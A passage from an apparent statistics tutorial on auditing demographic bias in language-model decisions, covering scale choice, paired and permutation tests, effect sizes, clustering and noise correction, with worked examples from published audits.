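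An auditor who ranks scenarios by bias faces the same choice. Model X's largest invented gap is 4.6 points, on job offers. If the base rate there is 50%, that gap is 0.18 in log-odds. Its gap on building permits is only 2.4 points, but with a base rate of 95% that would be 0.68 in log-odds, nearly four times as much. The table of invented gaps gives no base rates, so an auditor can't tell from it which scenario is worse. To keep the example simple, we assume from here on that the base rate is 50% in all ten scenarios. Each point is then worth about 0.04 in log-odds, and the scales give the same ranking.

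Even the sign of an average can change. Suppose an auditor tests one model on two scenarios:

| | Refund | Visa | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference group | 50% | 95% | |
| Other group | 44% | 98% | |
| Gap in percentage points | −6 | +3 | −1.5 |
| Log-odds difference | −0.24 | +0.95 | +0.35 |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.88 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Ratio of rejection rates | 1.12 | 0.40 | 0.76 |

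On average, the model is biased against the group in percentage points but in its favour in log-odds. The approval and rejection ratios both average less than 1, which indicates bias against the group for approvals but in its favour for rejections. All four averages are calculated correctly. If 1,000 people from the group apply in each scenario, 60 fewer get a refund and 30 more get a visa than would at the reference group's rates, which makes 30 fewer approvals overall. The log-odds average is positive because the model rejects 2% of the group's visa applicants, compared with 5% of the reference group's, and log-odds give much more weight to differences near 0% or 100%.

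Some statisticians prefer relative measures such as the odds ratio because they expect them to vary less between settings. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for medical researchers, describes relative effects as generally more stable across base rates. *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations* (2022) disputes the usual arguments for this. Real effects need not keep a constant odds ratio just because an odds ratio of 2 is possible at any base rate while a 10-point increase from 95% is impossible. The paper also notes that percentage-point differences may have looked more variable in past studies because the tests for variation differed in power. An auditor with dozens of scenarios can check which scale gives more stable gaps by plotting the gaps against the base rates on both scales.

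### Ceilings, floors and filtering

If nearly all of a model's decisions are "yes", bias in favour of a group can barely raise that group's rate of "yes" decisions, and even strong bias against a group may lower its rate only slightly. This is a *ceiling effect*, and the same problem at rates near zero is a *floor effect*. The Tamkin scenarios are prone to ceiling effects because Tamkin and colleagues asked for templates whose answer "leans towards 'yes'".

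*Discrimination by LLMs* ran the scenarios on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch and found that many questions drew a near-certain yes or no. It therefore reported its group averages twice, once for all 70 questions and once for those whose average yes probability was between 5% and 95%. The table shows the difference in percentage points between the most and least favoured of six ethnic and national backgrounds, for prompts that stated the background outright.

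| | All 70 questions | 5–95% only | Questions kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, English | 4.38 | 9.63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o, English | 2.61 | 10.22 | 18 |
| GPT-3.5, Dutch | 5.56 | 16.29 | 19 |
| GPT-4o, Dutch | 3.70 | 19.48 | 10 |

For GPT-4o in Dutch, the filter increased the difference more than fivefold. With and without the filter, the most favoured applicants were African-American and the least favoured were European-American. The averages imply that these two groups differed by about 1.1 points on the 60 questions the filter removed, so the ten it kept account for about three quarters of the overall difference. The study's text gives 19.48 points as the peak effect of background, and a reader who overlooks the filter could think this figure applies to all 70 questions.

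Filtering also reversed the comparison between the models. Across the full set of 70 questions, GPT-3.5 had the larger differences in both languages, but after filtering, GPT-4o did. Because the filter kept different questions for each model, the second comparison mixes differences between the models with differences between the questions. A fairer comparison would use only the questions on which both models were undecided.

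A filtered average leaves out near-certain cases, so it is a good measure of how much the group matters when the model could go either way, but a poor estimate of bias over all the model's decisions. Tamkin and colleagues chose log-odds partly to avoid filtering, since any filter would depend on the model. The drawback of log-odds is that a change from 99.5% to 99.9% counts as 1.61, more than a change from 50% to 80%, although it affects only four people in a thousand.

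### Clipping

Log-odds are infinite at a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so analysts first *clip* probabilities. They raise any value below a limit near 0 to that limit, and lower any value above a limit near 1 to that limit. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a study of methods that infer people's race from their names, used a lower limit of one in a million before taking logarithms.

The limit determines how much a near-certain answer affects the average. Suppose that in one filling the reference group's probability is 1.00 and the other group's is 0.99. The log-odds difference is −2.3 with a limit of one in a thousand and −9.2 with a limit of one in a million. If the scenario has 45 fillings per group and the other 44 show no difference, the average is −0.05 with the first limit and −0.20 with the second. One filling and an arbitrary limit can therefore produce an average difference at least twice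 as large as the gender differences that Havinga found in five of the six decision models.

Exact zeros and ones often come from rounding. Jev returns probabilities to two decimal places, as Mozo Quesada and colleagues note, so a 1.00 could be anything from 0.995 up. A limit of 0.005 is sensible for such data, because a smaller one would imply more certainty than two decimal places support. With raw token probabilities, the auditor can usually avoid clipping by subtracting the logarithm of p(no) from the logarithm of p(yes), which gives the log-odds directly. With repeated answers, auditors commonly add half a yes and half a no to the counts, so that 20 yeses out of 20 give log-odds of ln(20.5/0.5), or 3.7. Whichever method the auditor uses, repeating the analysis with a different limit is a useful check on whether the conclusion changes.

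### Which scale to use

Percentage points are the best scale for describing the consequences of a gap. They convert directly to numbers of people, they can be added across scenarios, and readers can understand them without training. Log-odds are better for modelling, for example in a regression over many scenarios with different base rates, because the predictions can't go below 0% or above 100% and gaps near 100% are compressed less. The selection-rate ratio belongs in a report when a legal standard calls for it, preferably next to the ratio of rejection rates.

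Neither main scale is enough without the base rate. In medicine, *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* recommends giving both an absolute and a relative effect, because a relative effect alone can make a small change in a rare outcome look large. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, reviews found that only 8% to 20% of trials reported both. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* suggests a simpler minimum of each group's rate and either kind of effect. Readers can calculate the difference and both ratios from the rates.

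For GPT-4o's answers to the Dutch prompts, an auditor could report average yes probabilities of 79.8% for European-American applicants and 83.5% for African-American applicants, a gap of 3.7 percentage points. In the study's regression, which allows each question its own base rate, the difference is 0.41 in log-odds. Converting the two averages to log-odds gives a difference of only 0.25, so the auditor should state which method produced the figure.

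## Test statistics, standardised effects and the unit of analysis

In the invented refund example, the gap is 2.0 percentage points for Model X and 0.20 points for Model Z, but only Z's gap is significant. A *test statistic* divides an estimate by its standard error, which gives 2.0/1.5 = 1.3 for X and 0.20/0.05 = 4.0 for Z. Z's statistic is larger because its standard error is much smaller. The common tests differ mainly in how they calculate the standard error.

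### Unmatched and matched fillings

If the two groups' fillings describe unrelated cases, the auditor can use the *two-sample t test*:

t = (m₁ − m₀) / √( s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀ ),

where m₁ and m₀ are the mean choice probabilities of the group and the reference group, s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations across their fillings, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of fillings. With many fillings, a t beyond ±1.96 is significant. With few, the threshold is higher, for example 2.31 for five fillings per group.

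Most audits use matched cases instead. Suppose a loan scenario has five applicants, from weak to strong, and the auditor presents each one twice, once as a member of each group. The figures are approval probabilities.

| Applicant | Reference group | Other group | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 20% | 23% | 3 |
| B | 35% | 36% | 1 |
| C | 50% | 54% | 4 |
| D | 65% | 67% | 2 |
| E | 80% | 85% | 5 |
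| *Mean* | 50% | 53% | 3 |
| *Standard deviation* | 23.7 | 24.5 | 1.6 |

The two-sample test gives a standard error of 15.3 points, so t is only 0.2 and the p-value is 0.85. It counts the large differences between weak and strong applicants as noise, although every applicant did better as a member of the other group.

The *paired t test* uses only the differences:

t = D̄ / (s_D / √n),

where D̄ is the mean difference, s_D is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs. The standard error is now 0.7 points, t is 4.2 and the p-value is 0.013. The gap is 3 points in both tests.

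Pairing helps because

s_D² = s₁² + s₀² − 2 r s₁ s₀,

where r is the correlation between the two columns. A strong applicant has a high probability in both, so subtraction removes the applicant's strength. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing for comparing two models on the same questions, since models tend to find the same questions hard. A bias audit usually gains more, because it compares one model with itself on two nearly identical texts. In the loan example, r is 0.998.

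### Yes-or-no pairs

When the model returns only decisions, most pairs get the same answer twice and contribute nothing to the gap. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the group's version gets a "yes", and c the number in which only the reference version does. The gap is (b − c)/n, and *McNemar's test* uses

(b − c)² / (b + c),

which is significant above 3.84 (1.96²). For the 2023 model that Gao and colleagues tested, 953 pairs favoured the White-sounding name and 443 the Black-sounding one, so the statistic is about 186.

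With few flips, an exact version is safer. If the group makes no difference, each flip is equally likely to go either way, so the p-value comes from the binomial distribution. Six flips in a group's favour and four against give a p-value of 0.75. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided form of this test to check whether compressing a model has made it less accurate. They also show how much precision an analyst loses by ignoring the pairing. If both rates are near 50% and one pair in ten flips, the unpaired formula gives a standard error 2.2 times as large as the paired formula does.

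### Permutation tests

A *permutation test* replaces the assumption of a normal distribution with reshuffled data. If the group has no effect, swapping the labels within a pair changes nothing, so each difference could just as well have had the opposite sign. The auditor flips the signs at random m times and counts how often the reshuffled mean is at least as far from zero as the real one. If this happens k times,

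p = (k + 1) / (m + 1).

The differences for the five loan applicants have only 32 possible combinations of signs, few enough to list. Only the all-plus and all-minus combinations produce a mean as far from zero as 3 points, so p = 2/32 = 0.06. The paired t test gave p = 0.013 because it assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, which five values can't confirm. A two-sided permutation test of this kind needs at least six pairs to reach significance at the 5% level.

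Permutation tests also work on probabilities and ratings, so auditors should not reduce these to yes or no before testing. When Kübler and colleagues compared a compressed Llama model with the original, the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.00001 on graded answers and 0.042 after they rounded the grades to pass or fail.

### Why t does not measure the strength of bias

Suppose each group has n unmatched fillings and both have the same standard deviation s. The standard error of the gap is then

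√( s²/n + s²/n ) = s √(2/n).

*Cohen's d* is the gap divided by s, so it expresses the gap in standard deviations. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives

t = gap / ( s √(2/n) ) = d √(n/2).

With d fixed at 0.1, t is 0.5 for 50 fillings per group, 2 for 800 and 10 for 20,000. The bias is the same in all three audits, and any nonzero d will push t arbitrarily far from zero if n is large enough. A t-value measures the evidence that a gap exists. An auditor who ranks models by t or by p-value partly ranks them by sample size and by how much their answers vary. Two models with the same gap, sample size and design can still have very different t-values if one model's answers vary less.

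### Cohen's d and models that barely vary

Cohen's *d* does not depend on the number of fillings, but it can be large even when the gap between groups is small, because it divides the gap by the standard deviation. Suppose a model's mean choice probabilities are 0.512 for one group and 0.508 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Then *d* = 0.004/0.001 = 4 for a gap of 0.4 percentage points. The conventional labels are the same as for Cohen's *h*, so 0.8 counts as large, and this *d* is five times that.

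In a study of people, the standard deviation describes how much people differ, which makes it a natural unit for measuring differences between groups. In an audit, it describes how much the model's answers vary with whatever the auditor chose to change, so d, the gap between groups divided by the standard deviation, depends on that choice. If a model judged a wide range of applicants and its answers had a standard deviation of 0.2, a gap of 0.004 would give a d of 0.02. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that low variability in models' answers can inflate statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect, while making the findings less important in practice.

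With matched data, an auditor must also choose which standard deviation to divide by when calculating d. In the loan example, dividing the 3-point gap by the standard deviation between applicants gives a d of 0.12, which is below the usual threshold for a "small" effect. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the differences gives 1.9. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) explains the versions of d for independent and matched designs, and argues that the version that reflects the correlation between paired scores suits questions about change within the same individual. Both are legitimate, but a reader who sees only "d = 1.9" can't tell that the gap is 3 points. An auditor who reports d should therefore also report the gap and name the standard deviation used.

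### The police-dispatch audit

The problem arises in real audits. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eleven models assign priorities to emergency calls, from 1 (no police response needed) to 5 (immediate specialised response). They wrote 15 pairs of calls, five each on religious appearance, gender and race, and tested them in English and Mandarin. In the religion and race pairs, one version described a person as Muslim or Black and the other left this out. In the gender pairs, one version had a woman and the other a man. Each model answered each version 30 times in each language at temperature zero, for 19,800 answers.

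For every combination of model, call and language, the researchers calculated the gap in mean priority between the two versions, ran a two-sample t test and computed d. The table shows the most striking results. A positive gap means the version with the Muslim person or the woman received a higher priority. The last column is the gap divided by d.

| Model and call | Gap in levels | Cohen's *d* | Standard deviation |
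|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERNIE 4.5, person followed home (English) | +0.933 | 5.20 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, man loitering at a monument (English) | −1.667 | −3.57 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, man loitering at a monument (Mandarin) | −1.533 | −2.43 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, person followed home (Mandarin) | +1.467 | 2.22 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, man loitering at a monument (Mandarin) | −2.000 | not given | |

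ERNIE has the smallest gap in the table and the largest d. Its figures would result if all 30 runs of one version received the same priority and 28 of the 30 runs of the other version received a priority one level away. If the other two runs had also been one level away, the gap would have been exactly one level, the standard deviation zero and d undefined. A zero standard deviation is probably why the study gives no d for Claude's two-level gap in Mandarin, the largest of all.

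The 30 runs of each version of a call used only ten distinct texts, so they are not 30 separate cases. To vary the wording, the researchers placed each call between an opening and a closing phrase, such as "Hi, can you hear me?" and "Okay, that is all." They had ten such pairs and used each one three times. At temperature zero, a repeated text should mostly get the same answer, but it did not always do so. If the answers were fully repeatable and the phrases were used equally, every gap would be a multiple of 0.1, and most of the gaps in the table are not. Kübler and colleagues explain that rounding errors can change a model's answers even at temperature zero, depending on the hardware, the software and the other requests in the same batch.

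A result can be significant when n counts runs but not when it counts texts. When a caller reported being followed home and described the follower as a Black man, MiniMax M2.5 gave the English call a priority 0.533 levels lower on average than the comparison version, with a d of −0.76. With n = 30 (three runs of each of ten texts), t is −2.9, which is significant. If the repeats added no information, n would be 10 and t about −1.7, which is not significant. On the other hand, both versions of a call had the same phrases in each run, and the two-sample test ignores this pairing. A better analysis would average the three runs of each text, calculate the difference between the two versions of each call, and test the ten differences.

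Even that analysis would only show whether a gap persists when the greeting changes. Every run used the same description of the incident, so the runs can't show how Claude would treat a Muslim man in another call about loitering. They are also weak evidence about models in general. Across all eleven models, the loitering call in English had an average gap of −0.233 levels (p < 0.001), but Claude alone accounts for about two thirds of that average. With the eleven models' gaps as the data points, t could be no further from zero than −1.6, which is not significant.

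The study's main finding rests on the contrast between the six calls about violence in progress, where the average absolute gap was 0.015 levels, and the nine more ambiguous calls, where it was 0.207. All 34 gaps of half a level or more came from the ambiguous calls. This contrast is large enough to take seriously, but the reported p-value of 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is too small because it treats 330 combinations of model, call and language as independent when they come from only 15 pairs of calls.

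### What runs, fillings and scenarios each sample

The *unit of analysis* is whatever the auditor counts as one independent data point. The right unit depends on how far the auditor wants to generalise.

| Question | Unit |
|---|---|
| Would these exact prompts produce the same gap if the auditor sent them again? | Run |
| Would other cases in the same scenario show the gap? | Filling |
| Would other names for the same group show it? | Name |
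| Would other kinds of decision show it? | Scenario |

Repeated runs can't replace fillings. Suppose an auditor runs n matched fillings R times each. The standard error of the gap, as an estimate for all such cases, is

√( s_F²/n + s_R²/(nR) ),

where s_F is the standard deviation of the true differences between fillings and s_R is the standard deviation of the difference between runs of the same filling. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two sources data noise and prediction noise. More runs reduce only prediction noise.

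With 45 fillings, s_F at 5 points and s_R at 10, the standard error is 1.67 points with one run, 0.88 with ten and 0.76 with a hundred. It cannot fall below 0.75 without more fillings. An auditor who treats the 4,500 differences from a hundred runs as independent gets a standard error of 0.17, less than a quarter of the correct 0.76.

Counting repeated runs as new cases lowers the p-value even when every run gives the same answers. Six flips in one direction and four in the other give a p-value of 0.75. If the auditor adds up ten identical runs, the counts become 60 and 40 and the p-value falls to 0.06. After a hundred runs they are 600 and 400, and the p-value is below one in a billion, although the auditor has learned nothing new about the cases. Kübler and colleagues use this kind of example to show why analysts must average the repeats of each item before testing.

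Some repetition is still worthwhile. Wang compared many model pairs and found that prediction noise is typically larger than data noise when both models answer the same questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming questions, pairing and averaging repeated answers reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for averaging over repeated runs. In Miller's example, a model's probabilities on a set of yes-or-no questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each probability becomes 0 or 1. The randomness between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs can't reduce it. The auditor would also be studying the model at a setting its users may not have chosen.

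*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) argues that in psychology experiments with models, repeated answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from different people, even if they are independent draws from that model. A thousand runs of a single model are therefore evidence about that model only.

### The clustered standard error

Fillings can also be related to one another. An auditor may write ten loan cases and reword each one ten times, or use the same name on fifty résumés. The cases or names then form *clusters*, and the differences within a cluster tend to resemble each other. With matched pairs, the *clustered standard error* is

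SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (D_ic − D̄) )² ),

where D_ic is the difference for pair i in cluster c, and n is the total number of pairs. The auditor subtracts the overall mean from every difference, adds up the results within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. If the pairs in a cluster all deviate in the same direction, the total for that cluster is large and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, their deviations mostly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

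Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each of 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on a set of maths problems in several languages and 1.10 on a reading test with about three questions per passage.

For clusters of equal size m, clustering multiplies the variance by roughly

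1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between members of the same cluster. With ten rewordings of each loan case and a ρ of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so 100 fillings are worth about 18 independent ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on maths problems generated from templates. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates.

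When the clusters are the same size, a simpler method is to average the differences within each cluster and treat the averages as the data, which gives nearly the same answer. Havinga therefore averaged the gender differences within each Tamkin scenario, then ran a permutation test on the 70 scenario means with 20,000 random sign flips. Treating all 3,150 pairs as independent would have answered a narrower question and made the result look more precise than it was. The Python library *evalci* (2026) provides paired and clustered comparisons for model evaluations.

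### When there are few independent units

All these formulas work best with many independent units. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with known true values and checked how often various intervals contained them. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. With 100 independent questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They did so less often with fewer questions, and neither pairing nor the clustered formula solved the problem.

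For a single approval rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Wilson or Bayesian interval, because neither shrinks to zero width when every answer is the same. For 20 rejections out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%. For clustered data, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right accuracy at every sample size they tested.

Resampling whole clusters, a common alternative, also fails when there are few of them. In Qiu's experiments, intervals made this way contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates of ten problems each. With programming tasks from only two software projects, the figure was 53%, and with one project it was zero, because a single cluster contains no information about how much clusters differ. Qiu then estimated that variation from other data, which brought the figure for single-attempt scores back to between 93% and 98%. An auditor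 with a single loan scenario has the same problem, because adding more applicants won't show how the model's bias varies between loans, jobs and visas.

### A steady model and an unsteady one

Significance can mislead for reasons other than the choice of unit. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had four models score 572 CVs from 0 to 100 against job descriptions in 11 occupations. They added one line to each CV, either a name or an explicit statement of gender, ethnicity or region of origin, and compared each group with a reference group. They also scored the unchanged CVs seven times to measure the noise floor.

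The decision model Jev varied very little between runs of the same CV, with a standard deviation of 0.50 points, compared with 4.11 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Both models had small demographic gaps. Jev's largest was 0.37 points, favouring candidates described as African over those described as North American, and Luna's largest was 0.33 points, favouring women over men. Yet 11 of Jev's 16 gaps were significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and none of Luna's were.

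Noise between runs explains most of this contrast. If a model scores each version of 572 CVs once, that noise alone gives the gap a standard error of about √(2/572) times the standard deviation between runs. This is 0.03 points for Jev and 0.24 for Luna. When gender is stated outright, Jev's gap between women and men is 0.12 points, or about four standard errors. Luna's gap is larger, at 0.33 points, but is only about 1.4 standard errors. Even Jev's largest gap would not have been significant with Luna's noise. The auditor would have to average about 68 runs of every version to bring Luna's noise down to Jev's level.

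Cohen's d would make a difference in variation between runs look like a difference in bias. The largest gap in points is almost the same for Jev and Luna, but dividing it by the standard deviation between runs gives 0.74 for Jev and 0.08 for Luna.

Ul Haq and colleagues decline to treat Luna's results as evidence of fairness. They tested significance with a paired *bootstrap*, which draws new samples of CVs from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap each time. This makes the CV the unit of analysis, so the results support conclusions about similar CVs. The test does not account for the choice of names, and the researchers acknowledge that name effects may depend partly on the names they used.

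Rerunning Luna on unchanged CVs dropped 29.6% of the candidates in its top five from the shortlist, compared with 2.9% for Jev. Adding a demographic line to a candidate's CV dropped between 24.5% and 50.0% of Luna's top candidates, depending on the line, and at most 8.2% of Jev's. A candidate screened by Luna therefore faces a much larger risk from random variation between runs than from any average gap in the study, and that variation could hide a bias several times as large as the one the tests detected in Jev.

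## Direction of effect, and statistics that discard it

Models X and Y both have a significance count of three, although all of X's significant gaps favour the group and two of Y's three go against it. Several other common summaries also drop the sign of each gap before combining the gaps.

### The sign convention

A positive gap is in the group's favour only if the choice probability always refers to the favourable answer. In a scenario about a layoff or an eviction, "yes" harms the person, so the auditor has to recode:

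choice probability = 1 − p(yes).

Suppose a model recommends eviction with a probability of 30% for tenants in the reference group and 36% for tenants in another group. An auditor who compares these "yes" probabilities gets a gap of +6 points, which looks like favourable treatment of the second group. If the auditor recodes the answers to compare the probabilities of the favourable decision, no eviction, they are 70% and 64%, so the gap is −6 points.

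Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, used the Tamkin scenarios to test whether the direction of bias depends on which answer is favourable. They had a language model write the opposite version of every prompt, so each decision appeared once with "yes" as the favourable answer and once with "no". With "yes" favourable, all eight models in their main test favoured women over men, by 0.05 to 0.14 in log-odds. With "no" favourable, and after recoding to account for the reversal, four favoured women, three favoured men and one showed no difference. Qwen2.5-7B changed from favouring women by 0.09 to favouring men by 0.69.

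Recoding corrects the arithmetic, but a model may still treat people differently when asked about eviction than when asked about renewing a lease. An auditor whose scenarios include both kinds of question should also report results for each kind separately.

An apparent reversal needs its own test, because two noisy gaps can easily differ in sign by chance. Vohra and Ravikiran tried to reproduce a published finding that models reverse the direction of their bias between rating applicants and ranking them. In their five models, the difference between the two formats was only 0.01, but its interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, wide enough to include a reversal of the published size.

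### The direction count and the sign test

The *direction count* is the number of scenarios whose gap has a given sign, whether or not the gap is significant. Models X and Z have positive gaps in all ten scenarios, and Model Y has positive gaps in six.

The *sign test* does for scenarios what the exact version of McNemar's test does for flipped pairs. It treats the sign of each gap as a coin toss, so the probability of exactly j positive gaps among n scenarios is

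C(n, j) / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j scenarios from n. The two-sided p-value is twice the probability of a count at least as lopsided as the real one. For X it is 2 × 1/1,024, or 0.002. For Y it is 0.75, as it was for six flips against four. Analysts usually leave out any gap of exactly zero.

With ten scenarios, nine gaps must point the same way for a significant result, because eight give a p-value of 0.11. With 70 scenarios, 44 are enough. The test can therefore detect a small, steady bias that no single scenario reveals. Seven of X's ten gaps are not significant on their own, but each adds to the evidence.

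But the test does not account for the size of the gaps. Model X's gap of 0.2 points on scholarships counts as much as its gap of 4.6 points on job offers. Models X and Z have the same p-value, although X's average gap is eleven times as large as Z's.

A lopsided count can also change when the audit is repeated. Even if the true gap in Model X were 2.2 points in all ten scenarios, an audit with a standard error of 1.5 points per gap would find all ten positive slightly less than half the time. One negative measured gap among ten is therefore weak evidence that the model treats the group worse in that scenario.

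### Scenarios that share names or wording

The sign test assumes that the scenarios are independent, which is false if the auditor uses the same few names in all of them. One name may suggest an older or richer person, for example, and shift every gap in the same direction for reasons unrelated to race. A sentence of instructions repeated in every scenario can do the same.

The effect on the p-value can be large. Suppose the model has no bias, and half the variance of each gap's error comes from the shared names and half is specific to the scenario. If the errors follow a normal distribution, all ten gaps will have the same sign in 2 of 11 audits, or 18%. If the gaps were independent, as the sign test requires, the figure would be 2 in 1,024, or 0.2%. An auditor can reduce the problem by drawing new names for each scenario and varying the wording of the instructions.

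Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, used sign tests to look for patterns across everyday decisions. They had GPT-5.4 write scenarios based on a US government list of daily activities, and write 20 personas for each of several racial, gender and political groups. The model then played each persona and chose between two actions, such as booking a clinic appointment through an app or by phone. Neither action is the favourable one, so the researchers coded direction in other ways, such as formal or informal.

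In 20 cases with a formal and an informal option, Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian personas. The first group's rate was lower in 15 of the 20 cases (p = 0.041).

This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers coded five such contrasts, six racial groups can be combined in many ways, and this comparison leaves out Hispanic personas, so one p-value just below 0.05 could easily arise by chance. The researchers also kept a scenario only if the groups differed significantly, and let GPT-5.4 try again up to three times if they did not. The 506 cases therefore cannot show how common such differences are, as the researchers acknowledge. But the filter did not depend on which group was ahead, so it would not by itself produce a consistent direction.

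Alexander and colleagues also reran 306 cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max. The order of the groups correlated positively with the order in GPT-5.4 in 92.8% and 94.1% of cases, respectively. A positive correlation is a lenient criterion, and the same two groups were furthest apart in only about 53% of cases. Both models also used the personas that GPT-5.4 had written, and the instructions for writing each persona included the scenario's question, so some of the agreement may come from the personas.

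### Gaps that cancel and noise that does not

Model Y's positive and negative gaps each total 12.1 points, so its mean gap is 0.0, even though the group gains 6.0 points on loans and loses 5.4 on job offers. An auditor who reported only this average would miss both effects, and the gain on loans does not help the people who were refused a job.

The *mean absolute gap*, which averages the sizes and ignores the signs, avoids this cancellation. It is 2.4 points for Y and 2.2 for X, so the two models look alike, although one favours the group everywhere and the other has no overall direction. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), which compared how models justify decisions about different groups, used absolute differences in its main analysis, so it added average signed differences to find out which groups were worse off. The direction varied between race, gender, age and religion.

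Absolute gaps have another fault. The errors in signed gaps tend to cancel, but without signs they can only add up. If a model has no bias and the errors follow a normal distribution, the mean absolute gap is still, on average,

√(2/π) × standard error ≈ 0.80 × standard error.

With a standard error of 1.5 points, an unbiased model would have an expected mean absolute gap of 1.2 points, about half the size of X's and Y's gaps. Noise alone would produce a figure above 1.8 in fewer than one in twenty audits of ten scenarios, so both models have real gaps. But with a standard error of 3 points, an unbiased model would have an expected mean absolute gap of about 2.4, the same as Y's, so ranking models by this statistic partly ranks them by noise.

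Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that noise inflates several measures of how much a model's accuracy differs between groups, and showed the same for other measures by simulation. This inflation can make one comparison look worse than another even when the true disparity is no larger. When they divided 5,000 simulated people among more groups, each group was smaller, so its estimated accuracy was noisier and the measured disparity grew, although the true disparity did not.

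The remedy they recommend, which dates from 1954, is to work with squares and subtract the noise. A measured gap is the true gap plus an error. Its square is therefore the true gap squared, plus the error squared, plus a cross-term that averages to zero. Applied to the gaps in an audit, this gives

mean squared true gap ≈ mean of (gap²) − mean of (standard error²).

For X this is 7.06 − 2.25 = 4.81, and the square root gives a typical true gap of 2.2 points. For Y it is 9.96 − 2.25 = 7.71, and the square root gives 2.8 points. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the auditor reports it as zero.

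| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive gaps | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Sign test, p-value | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.002 |
| Mean gap | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.20 |
| Mean absolute gap | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.20 |
| Mean absolute gap expected without bias | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| Typical true gap after correction | 2.2 | 2.8 | 0.20 |

Y's individual biases are typically larger than X's, even though Y's average is zero. Part of the difference comes from squaring, which gives more weight to the largest gaps, such as Y's on loans, job offers and scholarships.

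The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict from US census data who earns more than $50,000, and measured how often it correctly identified high earners in each racial group and each age group. The 95% intervals for the variance between groups excluded zero before the correction and included it afterward.

The usual bootstrap intervals for the corrected figure can also be wrong, because resampling adds more noise to data that are already noisy. In simulations with 100 groups and no true differences, the 95% intervals never contained the true value of zero. Lum and colleagues fixed this by subtracting about twice the noise variance from each bootstrap sample. The intervals then contained the true value more than 99% of the time when the groups were equal, and 93% to 95% when they differed.

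### Signed and unsigned bias side by side

Opposite biases can also cancel out when an audit averages across models instead of scenarios. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured bias both with and without its sign. It tested 24 models, half from US developers and half from Chinese ones, on 576 requests for help with shifting power. The users wanted to gain power at nobody's expense, reduce someone else's power, or take that power for themselves. Another 192 requests shifted no power but were of kinds that models often refuse. The researchers varied the nationalities involved, the language or the type of user, and recorded which requests each model refused.

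Their signed measure is

(b − c) / (b + c),

where b is the number of requests that the model refuses only in the changed version, and c the number it refuses only in the original. It runs from −1 to +1. Averaged over models, it shows whether they share a direction.

Their unsigned measure is the absolute value of the same fraction, minus the value expected by chance. The subtraction matters most when few answers change. If four answers change and each is equally likely to go either way, the absolute value averages 0.375, compared with about 0.08 if a hundred change. Without the subtraction, the models whose answers changed least often would tend to look the most biased.

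The overall direction of change was the same across models when the user was an AI agent instead of a person. On the three types of power-shifting request, the signed measure was between 0.42 and 0.53, so 71% to 76% of the changed answers went against the agent.

Results for nationality were less uniform. The researchers compared requests in which a user from the US or an allied country targeted someone from China or one of its allies with the same requests in the opposite direction. On power-shifting requests, the unsigned measure was 0.14 above chance (interval 0.09 to 0.19). For pairs of neutral countries, where no bias should appear because the two sides are arbitrary, the measure was −0.004. The shared direction was weaker. Models were somewhat less likely to refuse to help reduce the power of a target on the US side (odds ratio 0.83). For requests to take the target's power, the odds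 ratio was 0.88 and not significant after correction. Raw refusal rates differed between the two sides by at most 1.7 percentage points.

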